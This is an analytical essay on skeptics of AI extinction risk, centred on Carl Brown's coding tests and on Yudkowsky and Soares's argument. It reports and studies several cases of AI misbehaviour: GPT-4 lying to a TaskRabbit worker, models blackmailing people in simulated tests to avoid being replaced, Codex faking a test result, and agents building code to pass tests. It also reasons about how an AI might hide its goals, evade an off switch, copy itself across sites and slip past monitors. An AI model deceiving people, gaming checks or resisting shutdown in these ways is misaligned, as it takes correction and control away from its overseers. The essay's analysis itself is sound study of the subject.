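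Collier has a video about this problem, known as Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of noticing a commentator's mistakes on a subject one knows and then trusting the same commentator on everything else. The data scientist found her channel through that video, and he notes that it is relevant to his corrections. He caught the mortgage error because he works in lending. Viewers who don't work in the field should probably check Collier's other factual claims before repeating them, and do the same with claims by a physicist who says machines are about to take over.

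## Programmers who test AI capability claims

Programmers can test a claim that an AI tool writes software by giving the tool a task and reading the code it produces. On YouTube programming channels, the host repeats a company's demonstration or inspects it closely, then reports what the tool did. Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs also reuses his own tests to compare models. In one of the channel's videos, four AI systems each build a web server. Another compares OpenAI's then-new o1 model with the models in his earlier videos.

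### The Devin demonstration

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Devin is a coding agent, a program in which a language model runs commands and edits files until it finishes a task. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quotes the company's claim that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. A promotional video, "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle", seemed to show one of these jobs.

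Brown answered in April with a 25-minute video, "Debunking Devin", in which he compared the customer's request with the work on the screen. The customer wanted instructions for running an existing project on Amazon's servers. Devin wrote code instead, and some of the errors it fixed were in files that weren't in the original project and that it had evidently created itself. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* lists similar criticisms. One of Devin's commands took the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five. The project's own instructions worked after Brown changed one line, and he finished the job in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat ran into the next day.

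The company's claim was false, because the video did not show Devin completing a paid job. Brown's inspection is weaker evidence about what Devin could do, since whoever set up the demonstration never gave it the customer's full request. He also praised the tool in the title of an earlier video, "No, Devin is not a Software Engineer. but it *is* really cool."

After Devin went on general sale in December 2024, paying customers could run proper trials. For *Testing Devin* (2024), an engineer at Liquid AI gave it ten tasks on a chat application. It completed the simplest and partly completed another, at a total cost of $212. For *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a team at Answer.AI tried 20 tasks and recorded 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results. TweakTown's failure rate of 85 percent includes the inconclusive results, and the rate without them is 70 percent. The team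 was puzzled that Devin could connect one service to another but struggled with jobs that seemed simpler.

The Liquid AI engineer was much more positive about Devin four months later. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the engineer compares Devin to three to five interns for each human engineer and pays $500 a month to use it on personal projects, but still reports that AI tools fail when a task becomes slightly more complex. Cognition's own 2025 performance review rates Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", which is closer to Brown's view than to the launch slogan. But the company also reports that customers had accepted hundreds of thousands of Devin's code changes, more than someone who had seen only the 2024 video would have expected.

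### Brown's arguments from GPT-5 and a compiler

Brown's Devin video is about a false advertisement, but in his 2026 essay for Internet of Bugs he uses disappointing products as evidence against warnings of extinction. He says GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, failed to live up to the vast majority of the promises about it, and he takes this as strong evidence that AI is not on track to reach human level. He also writes that there is "literally zero evidence" that AI will be able to improve itself without human direction. He cites a group of coding agents that tried to write a C compiler from scratch and, he says, "did a horrible job". If they can't write one of the best-understood programs in existence, he sees no reason to believe they can improve the code behind their own intelligence.

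The argument from GPT-5 compares the model with OpenAI's advertising, but a comparison with earlier models is more useful for forecasting. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the research nonprofit METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate to be 214 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025, and about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. OpenAI may well have promised too much, but GPT-5 was a large advance on this measure.

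### What the agents built

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small file, did the work, merged its code with the others' and took another task. The agents had no internet access, and Carlini did not direct them from task to task. Over two weeks, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. Their compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three families of processor, and it passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

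Carlini is frank about the defects:

- On ordinary PC processors, the first stage of starting Linux needs a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The new compiler produced more than 60, so it hands that stage to GCC, an established free compiler.
- The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video.
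- The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of its own optimizations on and all of GCC's off.
- Toward the end, new features and repairs often broke something that had worked before.

Carlini also contributed more than "from scratch" suggests. He spent most of his effort on tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC to compile most of Linux and the new compiler for only a random part, so that each agent could look for a different bug. Brown's phrase "without human direction" still matters somewhat, because a person decided what to build, how to measure success and what to do when progress stopped.

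Anthropic published the compiler's code, so outside experts could inspect it. Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, called it "real progress, a milestone for the industry" in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), but found nothing new in it. Models had learned from the code of two well-known compiler projects, GCC and LLVM, and he thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of them. He also saw signs that the agents had designed parts of the compiler to pass the tests, and expected it to do badly on other programs. The Register's *Anthropic's AI-built C compiler is not all that impressive*, according to an aggregator's summary, reported that the compiler sometimes couldn't find the system's C library and so failed on "Hello World", the first program many students write. That failure is embarrassing, but a wrong file path is relatively easy to fix.

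John Regehr (2026) tested how badly the compiler generalizes. His research group makes tools that generate random programs to find miscompilations, in which a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. An earlier check with two of the tools had found 14 miscompilations in 101 programs and 5 in another 101. Regehr reduced each failure he found to a few lines and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool produced no miscompilations. If those programs are a fair random sample, the remaining failure rate on programs of that kind is very likely below 1 in 60,000.

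This partly answers Lattner's worry, although Regehr's tools generate only part of the C language and he is sure there are more bugs in the rest. He writes that the compiler "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers, but that many programmers couldn't create one this capable in six months. Brown's "horrible job" is a harsh but defensible opinion if GCC is the standard, but he is wrong that AI "Can't build a functional C compiler".

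Brown also doesn't mention that Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, which did worse. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. Carlini had not expected this so early in 2026, and writes that it leaves him "feeling uneasy". He has an incentive to please his employer, and Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both released tools for running several agents that week. Still, anyone can download the compiler and check his account.

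### Longer tasks, unfinished software

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the model that wrote the compiler. The model fails half the time at this horizon, so the estimate doesn't mean it can replace a person for 12 hours. In March 2026 METR also corrected an error that had inflated recent estimates by up to a fifth. It considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and could give only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The trend to early 2026 is fairly clear, but the limits of these tests leave the current level of the best models uncertain.

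Ability on a test also has to lead to software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. An engineer's experience in Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* suggests one reason. In January he told Newport that Claude Code had cut a week's work to about two days. Months later he said that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He explained that code from an agent looks reasonable and that bugs are hard to find in code you didn't write.

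Other developers report better results. *Grounded take on agentic coding* describes a product in commercial use that grew from about 100,000 lines of code to about 150,000. The programmer says AI generated nearly everything he added in the last month, and he denies that any of it is slop. But he reviewed and adjusted the generated code himself, so his case is evidence for using agents under supervision.

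Research is a harder test than programming, and the skeptics have a better case there. Carlini's agents could always compare their work with GCC's, but as Lattner puts it, "There is no test suite for an idea that does not exist." In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents questions from unpublished AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they support Brown's doubt that AI can improve itself without people. They don't support his reason for that doubt, since the engineering went well.

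### From a failed product to a baseless warning

Brown's argument from coding failures comes to this:

1. Today's best systems fail at tasks far easier than defeating humanity.
2. So dangerous AI is far off.
3. So the warnings are baseless.

A fair test of a claim about today's systems needs the best available model, a competent user and a task that resembles the danger. A system may fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Results also go out of date quickly. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026), Justin Lebar, who has worked on compilers at Google and OpenAI, described using AI to find miscompilations. Anthropic released a new model the next day, and he soon added that each serious bug might now cost a fifth as much to find, though with "very large error bars".

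Anyone who concludes that dangerous AI is far off needs to know how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is now. If the time horizon is h now, danger begins at H, and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is d × log₂(H/h) months. Suppose h is 12 hours and H is a working year, about 2,000 hours, chosen only as an illustration because nobody knows where danger would begin. The horizon must then double about 7.4 times. That takes two and a half years at four months per doubling, which is in line with several estimates from 2026. It takes a little over four years at seven months per doubling, METR's older rate, and almost fifteen at two years per doubling.

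If a skeptic proved that the tests overstate the models' abilities and the true horizon is only three hours, that would set the trend back by two doublings, or eight months at the recent rate. Proof that progress is slowing would add a much longer delay, so Brown's argument that larger models will no longer bring a transformation supports his case better than the compiler does. The trend could also break at lengths METR cannot yet measure, perhaps because projects that last months require abilities that a day's work doesn't.

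Coding tests also measure a kind of reliability that matters more for some dangers than for others. A compiler has to be right nearly every time, but a hacker needs only one attack to work. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 10 percent chance of success, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one succeeds. OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being dependable engineers. A long plan that can't survive a mistake requires much more reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete 500 steps in a row less than 1 percent of the time, unless it could notice and repair its errors. Unreliable coding is therefore fairly good evidence against a takeover that depends on a long secret plan, but poor evidence against a damaging cyberattack.

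Warnings about dangerous AI aren't necessarily baseless even if it is far off. If it is forty years away and alignment takes thirty years to solve, people can wait at most ten years before starting work. To call the warnings baseless, a skeptic must show either that the danger is close to impossible or that people can safely put off preparing for it. Brown gives some support for the second when he writes that if AI does start to move closer to improving itself, "there will be clear evidence of it". That would be reassuring if the evidence came early enough and people agreed on what it meant. But Brown took the compiler as proof of incompetence, while Carlini took it as a reason for unease.

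### Programmers who changed their minds

Brown has changed his own view of coding tools. In the title of an early video, he claimed that a coding AI like Devin can "NEVER" replace experienced engineers. After testing o1 in 2024, he published "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that." The two titles don't quite contradict each other, since a job can change a great deal without disappearing. But he was evidently willing to report a result he disliked, which is a good reason to take his tests seriously.

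*Karpathy on Claude Code*, a third-party summary, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did about 80 percent of his coding by hand, with autocomplete, in November 2025 and left about 80 percent to agents in December. Dan Luu changed his mind after Codex faked a test result, as he describes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Codex had produced a video that seemed to reproduce a bug, but it had built an artificial browser environment to do so. Luu writes, without irony, that this was a great experience. He wanted more of it, so he began to use agents more and more. Newport's engineer changed his mind twice and now mostly writes code by hand.

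All four changed their minds about how useful the tools are. None connects that change with extinction, and they don't need to, because a useful tool isn't necessarily dangerous. Luu's story bears a little on alignment, since the agent produced something that looked like success instead of doing what he wanted.

Other programmers reach their views on risk in different ways. Casey Muratori debated extinction with Liron Shapira, a software engineer and YouTuber who fears it. Shapira's chapter list includes "Why Coding Agents Don't Faze Casey", but also a chapter on the future Muratori expects, which Shapira labels cynical. In *AI Took His Job, But He's Trying to Stay Optimistic*, Shapira reports that a former big-tech developer who makes videos as Asian Dad Energy thinks AI doomerism is "getting out of control". He and Shapira debated a collapse of the AI bubble and "techno-feudalism". Neither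 topic requires AI to be weak, and the title suggests that he lost his job to AI, which would give him a personal reason not to think it is.

### When AI looks like cryptocurrency

Brown concludes too much from a test. Some technically minded people make the opposite mistake and dismiss the risk without testing anything, because AI reminds them of cryptocurrency. The two are similar in that some of the same investors promoted both, in much the same language. Anyone who remembers their promises that blockchains would replace banks has reason to distrust their next promise.

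But the resemblance is mostly between the sellers. It extends to the technology only if people also have little use for AI apart from speculating on its price, which is plainly not the case in software. Newport surveyed more than 300 developers last winter, and most described moving from writing their own code to instructing agents. The respondents were Newport's readers, probably not a random sample, and some have since regretted the change, but they were using the tools to do their jobs.

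A fall in AI share prices would not show whether AI is dangerous, though the comparison also tempts people to read it that way. Internet companies lost most of their market value between 2000 and 2002, but the internet still went on to change commerce and the press. A crash in AI stocks could slow research by cutting off money for computers, which would be a reason to expect any danger to come later, but it would not make existing models less capable.

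Occasional users can make a similar mistake when they try a chatbot, remember its worst answer and keep citing it for a year. At the recent rate, the time horizon METR measures doubles about three times a year, so the model these users describe may have had an eighth of the current time horizon.

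## A skeptic's restatement of the extinction argument, step by step

Carl Brown's coding tests count against the extinction argument only if they contradict one of its premises, so it matters which premises he thinks it has. In "AI Doomer Doublethink", his 2026 essay for Internet of Bugs, he writes them out, which few debunkers do. He promises his best version of the argument, with his "inner skeptic" suppressed as far as he can manage. Shortened and grouped, it goes like this:

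1. Developers grow AI systems rather than build them.
2. So nobody can understand or predict these systems.
3. So the systems will necessarily be misaligned, with priorities different from ours, and will necessarily come into conflict with humanity.
4. Human-level AI is inevitable, and it will improve itself until it is better than any human at every intellectual task.
5. This will happen too fast for people to keep up, and the AI will kill everyone before anyone can mount a defense.
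6. So stopping superintelligence should be our top priority, and it must be made illegal.

Brown names Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as one source of this story. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years on alignment research and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The book's thesis, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn as they call for*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Brown's version leaves out both of the thesis's conditions, that someone builds superintelligence and that they use something like today's methods.

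### Grown systems and wrong goals

Brown fairly reports the premise about growing AI. Soares says in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), that if an AI tries to escape during a lab test, no programmer can find the line of code responsible and delete it. He says that when ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, which largely didn't work.

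Speaking for himself, Brown calls statements like "we don't know how they work" "disingenuous at best". Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* takes the middle position that researchers know some things about how language models work but not others. The charge of bad faith is hard to sustain, because many specialists also say they don't know how the models work. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, one of the book's online resources, reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American and British governments that recent advances had "resolved" the problem, and that researchers who study the inside of these models publicly denied it.

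Brown's version departs most from the book in its inference to "necessarily misaligned." He derives bad goals directly from unpredictability, while Soares reasons from a comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection favored people who reproduced, and it gave them a taste for sugar and fat because that taste once led them to eat well. Their descendants invented Oreos and birth control. An observer of early humans could not have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or about other things that happened to lead to it, because they would have behaved the same way in either case. Soares thinks the same is true of a helpful chatbot. It may have the goals its makers intended, or it may have other drives that produce helpful answers during training and something else once the system has more options.

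The missing premise is that training selects for behavior, that many different sets of drives can produce the same behavior, and that developers can't yet choose among them. Unpredictability matters because it keeps developers from checking the result. Soares also says that people could in principle make an AI that does good things, but he thinks they won't manage it with present tools, and he calls building superintelligence with those tools "a death sentence". He is confident in this forecast about current methods, but Brown turned it into a claim of logical necessity, which is much easier to refute.

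One weakness of the evolution analogy is that developers can examine a model, choose its data and retrain it, whereas evolution could do none of this on purpose. Soares answers that retraining tends to replace one set of unwanted drives with another. His example is Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after Elon Musk tried to make it less "woke". The episode shows that crude retraining can go badly wrong, but it is little evidence of what careful retraining could achieve.

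Brown also leaves out the reason for expecting conflict. He treats conflict as "pretty much the definition of misaligned", but a chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned without being at war with them. Soares relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, computers and raw materials. In his argument, a powerful AI with an odd goal would keep building, and it would kill people without hating them, as the builders of a skyscraper kill ants. Soares calls this part of the argument central.

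By omitting it, Brown misses a good objection. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, asks why an AI wouldn't decide it has enough, as people often do. Soares replies that someone who has had enough of a career turns to something else they want, such as time with family, and that companies have no use for a lazy AI. But a company may want a hard-working AI without wanting one with unlimited ambitions, so the commercial incentive doesn't show that AI would leave no room for people on the planet.

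### Traffic and search engines

Brown answers the premise about unpredictability with two examples of unpredictable systems that don't threaten to make us extinct, road traffic and the indexes behind pre-AI internet search. Engineers have to run experiments to learn how a change in signs or vehicles will affect road safety. A search index changes constantly as programs collect new pages, so nobody can say exactly which part of which index on which machine produced a given result.

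But traffic as a whole has no goal, and most drivers want to get home alive, which limits the surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that developers can't find and remove a dangerous goal in an AI they don't understand.

Brown is right, though, that people can manage a system by experiment without understanding it in detail, and AI developers do much the same. But the experiments have to be representative. Soares imagines a country that tests a future dictator by putting him in charge of a village for a week. A good man would behave well, but so would a tyrant who wanted the army. Traffic, by contrast, doesn't change because an engineer is measuring it. Brown's comparison works only if the behavior of today's systems in tests is a good guide to how stronger ones will behave in use. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that a more capable system would recognize the difference between testing and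 use and have a reason to exploit it.

### Self-improvement and speed

Brown's version depends heavily on self-improvement, for which he sees no evidence. But when Greenberg asks how central self-improvement is to the thesis, Soares answers, "It's not central at all." Soares considers it plausible, though less so for tangled systems that may not understand themselves any better than we understand them. In his view, an AI that people made smarter than themselves through ordinary research would be just as dangerous.

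Brown's objection applies better to two other sources than to the book, whose argument does not need the premise. Alignment Forum's *Recursive Self-Improvement* attributes to Yudkowsky the argument that a self-improving AI would probably produce a fast, abrupt and local jump in capability, and *AI 2027* also relies on AI that automates its own research.

Soares leans toward thinking that the field needs another insight beyond language models, so the claim that AI is "on track" for human level isn't his either. He says Yudkowsky may give those models better odds. Soares also urges people to push back whenever someone calls superintelligence inevitable. In Brown's summary, superintelligence is inevitable and should also be banned, a contradiction that the book avoids.

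On speed, Brown cites chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* as the doomers' evidence that machines overtake people very quickly. Chess is a poor example, because programmers needed about four decades after the first complete chess programs to beat the world champion in 1997. Soares instead compares humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are very similar, but only humans have walked on the moon, so a small change in a mind may sometimes make an enormous difference. Since nobody knows where such thresholds lie, he says, nobody can be confident that superintelligence is far away. He can imagine it taking two years or twelve. Soares is arguing that the timing is uncertain, but Brown restates this as a prediction that the end will come too fast to notice.

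### The off switch

Brown published his video "No, AI Will Not Doom Us All" on October 13, 2025, and it had about 36,000 views by early November. According to its description, on a copy of the Internet of Bugs (2025) page, it responds especially to the book's "school of thought". In a chapter called "The Last-Ditch Off-Button", Brown argues that people can switch the machines off. The button is probably the electricity supply, since he links to articles about the energy needs of data centers and about blackouts. On that reading, his argument is that every AI runs on hardware that needs power and people control the power, so people can stop any AI.

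For an ordinary faulty product this is basically right, and Soares agrees that people could turn off a data center. Even then, powerful systems run across many machines, so there is no single plug, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. Somebody also has to be willing to shut the system down, and *Can we just pull the plug?*, another of the book's online resources, points out that companies don't like to turn off their revenue. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* compares the decision to the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman, after which others pressured the board into taking him back.

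Now suppose a system has a goal its makers would reject, can plan, and knows about the switch. If it acts openly today, it has some chance p of succeeding before they shut it down. If it behaves well and waits until it is more capable or more widely used, its chance is q. Whenever q is larger than p, waiting serves its goal better. The system can reach that conclusion by comparing the two plans, without any fear of death. While it waits, it does what its makers ask, so they see no reason to use the switch.

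The wait also gives it time to copy itself. Suppose it has copies at 50 sites and the authorities have a 98 percent chance of shutting down each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, and a single surviving copy could start copying itself again. The chance of stopping them all would be higher if a government order reached every site at once, and lower if the system chose its hiding places well. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest it could hide in a rogue state's data center or run smaller versions of itself on stolen computers.

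Brown's argument works only if people notice the problem early, are willing to act, and control every place where a dangerous copy could run. The last condition is more plausible if such a system needs thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to steal unnoticed. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires a system that has a goal worth protecting, conceals it, escapes, and remains dangerous on whatever hardware it finds. That last requirement is a gap in their reply, because a copy small enough to hide may also be much less capable.

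The evidence from 2026 about whether people would notice in time is mixed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up monitoring that alerts staff to dangerous behavior. Staff must pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and reliably caught only eight. Anthropic designed the attacks to be hard to catch, but a system trying to avoid shutdown would presumably do the same.

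Some of the people Brown criticizes want an off switch more than he does. Soares says the world would be saner if every data center had one. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes procedures for quickly halting advanced systems and criticizes the lack of anything like a factory's emergency button. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that countries need to build the capability to stop and to verify that others have stopped. Brown treats an off switch as already available, but these groups are asking governments to create one.

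### The takeover stories

Brown spends almost four minutes of the video on the "Stupidity of Scenarios you're supposed to believe". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the middle part of the book offers one such scenario, a specific science fiction story of how disaster might happen, which the book presents only as an example.

Any detailed story is unlikely to come true as written. Ten events that each have an 80 percent chance, given the ones before, will all happen only about 11 percent of the time. But the total risk of extinction is the combined chance of every route to it, including routes nobody has thought of, so showing that one story is implausible removes only that story's share of the risk. To do more, a skeptic would have to find a step that every route needs and show that it's very hard. A good candidate is replacing the human workers who keep power stations and chip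 factories running, since an AI that killed them before it could replace them would soon stop running too.

Soares uses a chess comparison to defend his reluctance to say how extinction would happen. If a six-year-old plays Magnus Carlsen, anyone can predict the winner, but almost nobody can predict what the board will look like just before the end. In the essay, Brown calls a similar example from the book, about Aztecs who didn't recognize the threat in the Spanish ships, an "argument from ignorance". His objection is partly right. The examples explain why a weaker side may not foresee how it will lose, but they assume that the other side is far stronger and hostile, or at least indifferent. The chess comparison also gives both players equal pieces, whereas humanity would start with the factories, armies and power stations, and even a brilliant player can lose if he starts with little more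 than a king.

### Airlines and asteroids

In the video, Brown argues that AI safety should resemble airline safety rather than asteroid defense. Asteroid defense prepares for a single enormous impact that may not come for millions of years, while airline safety deals with machines people use every day. Investigators study each accident, regulators change the rules, and flying has become remarkably safe. Brown also links the word "accountability" to coverage of Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The airline comparison suits AI in one important respect, because AI, unlike an asteroid, has manufacturers whom a court can punish.

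Soares answers that people's first theories about a new technology are always a little wrong, and that superintelligence allows no retries. So the airline model works if dangerous AI gives warning through smaller accidents of the same kind. OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in are a good example of learning from such accidents, and they support Brown's argument. The model fails if a system that can hide its aims misbehaves seriously only when it expects to win.

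Brown illustrates the difficulty with Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine cleanly only during them, so the cars passed for years. People wrote that software, so courts could hold them responsible. The worry with AI is that training might produce a similar trick without anyone intending it.

The airline model is also stricter than it sounds, because an aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before it carries any passengers. Soares similarly wants whoever is rushing ahead to bear the burden of proof, and such a rule might well stop a company from training a system whose goals it couldn't check. Brown and Soares would still disagree about which systems need the rule and what evidence would satisfy it.

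### Whether the argument justifies a race

Brown says the doomers "wisely stop" after calling for a ban because the rest of the argument would embarrass them. As he continues it, no law can cover every country capable of building superintelligence, and nobody could verify compliance, since AI development produces nothing like the radiation from a nuclear test. Only another superintelligence could resist a hostile one, so "our side" must build one first and hope to control it. Every other consideration, including the harm AI does now, has to wait. He says this makes Silicon Valley the hero of the story.

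History partly supports him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policymakers adopted the ideas that AGI was imminent and that whoever reached it first would dominate, and then made it their strategy to beat China. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warns of a dangerous period around the arrival of superintelligence and concludes that "the United States must win". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concedes that people who expect superintelligence have more reason than most to care who gets it, but argues that safety rules would hardly affect the outcome of the race.

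But a race doesn't follow from the book's premises. If superintelligence kills everyone no matter who builds it, the winner of the race dies too. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, from the book's online resources, says an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." Brown's extension works only if "our side" has a decent chance of controlling its system, but his own summary says such systems are necessarily misaligned.

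Simple arithmetic shows how much the race depends on that change. Let c be the chance that people survive if their own side races and wins. Let f be the chance that a ban fails and somebody builds superintelligence anyway. Assume the worst, that everyone dies if the ban fails. A ban then gives a survival chance of 1 − f, so it beats racing whenever f is less than 1 − c. If c is 10 percent, the ban is the better choice unless it is more than 90 percent likely to fail. If c is 80 percent, racing is the better choice whenever the ban is more than 20 percent likely to fail. People who think life under a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as death will also be more willing to race, as long as they believe anybody can control one.

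Yudkowsky and Soares also go further than Brown says they do. The book's resources include *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and MIRI followed it in November 2025 with a longer draft agreement for the United States and China. Both drafts rely on counting chips, which are easier to find than software. Leading AI companies train their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. One Taiwanese company makes most of these chips, using machines that only one Dutch company builds. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that a hidden site running 10,000 such chips on diesel generators would need about one tank truck of fuel a day, and that 200,000 chips would need 20.

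The drafts would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used, and require reports on runs above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A cheater could get there sooner by networking several small clusters, which the treaty also forbids.

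Brown is wrong that training superintelligence leaves nothing to detect, at least while it takes a data center that uses as much electricity as a small city. His off-switch argument even requires governments to have much of the ability they would need to detect this training. If an AI moved to a hostile country, other governments could cut its power only by finding the data center and persuading or forcing that country to act. A government that can do this can also find many of the places where people train such systems.

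His argument about the future is stronger. According to the book's own resources, better algorithms will let people do more with fewer chips. The treaty therefore also restricts research, which is much harder to observe than a building. A MIRI researcher's talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless uses of chips from dangerous ones. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site says that monitoring cannot last forever. It proposes using the time monitoring provides to find another way out, perhaps by making people smarter, which is a very uncertain plan.

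Enforcement carries its own danger. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft agreement would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. Soares cites the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as a precedent, but striking a nuclear power would be more dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction could reasonably fear the agreement more than the technology.

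The nuclear precedent also offers limited reassurance. According to the treaty draft, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it would not survive one with superintelligence. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they answer that a country that understood the threat would not want to cheat, because its own system would kill its leaders. Nuclear weapons are different because their owners can control them. But their proposed treaty therefore depends on persuading governments of the claim that Brown disputes, and a government that found the claim merely plausible might still decide that a 10 percent risk was worth taking.

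## Disputes over reports of alarming model behavior

Carl Brown's restatement of the extinction argument includes, as evidence, the claim that signs of misalignment already exist. In his Internet of Bugs essay, he describes experiments that put a model in a "contrived" situation where its goals conflict and an act that might harm someone would resolve the conflict. He grants that models often choose the harmful response, but he objects to the usual reports that an AI tried to blackmail or murder someone, which he says "aren't accurate descriptions".

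A headline about an AI that blackmails people to survive runs together four claims:

- The model produced the output.
- Nobody asked for it.
- It came from a stable goal, which the model would also pursue in other settings.
- It would happen in ordinary use.

Different claims about alarming model behavior need different evidence. A transcript is enough to show that a model produced an output, but to show that nobody asked for it, researchers have to publish the full instructions, including any hints. Behavior that persists when researchers change the scenario and the wording is evidence of a stable goal. Only records of ordinary use, or tests that closely resemble it, can show how the model behaves in ordinary use. Many of the disputes arise because someone has good evidence for one of these claims but announces a different one.

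### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The oldest well-known report came out with GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one trial, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had told GPT-4 to reason aloud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

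OpenAI's technical report describes a single exchange, so it can't show how often the behavior occurs. According to the report, testers found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources, which retellings tend to leave out. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher operated one on its instructions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reviewed the published details in 2023 and concluded that the model had acted much less independently than the headlines implied.

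Even if this criticism is right, the model still lied to a real person, and OpenAI's account mentions no instruction to deceive anyone. But one exchange can't show that the model had a stable goal, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 could not message strangers.

### The simulated blackmail

Anthropic published two blackmail tests in 2025. In both, a model handling email at a fictional company learns that someone plans to replace it and that this person is having an affair. The first appeared in May in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4. According to Sify, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 percent of runs. The second, in June, covered 16 models from several developers. eWeek's *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be* gives blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

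There is no serious doubt that the models wrote these messages. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces one that ends, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." CivAI, an outside group, built a live demonstration of the same scenario, *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, and reports the same result.

The claim that nobody asked for blackmail is also largely true. eWeek reports that even a direct instruction not to blackmail reduced it but did not eliminate it. But the researchers supplied the secret and the deadline, and they removed alternatives by telling the models that other decision makers were unavailable. In the May test, which Fortune (2025) calls "highly engineered", they also encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

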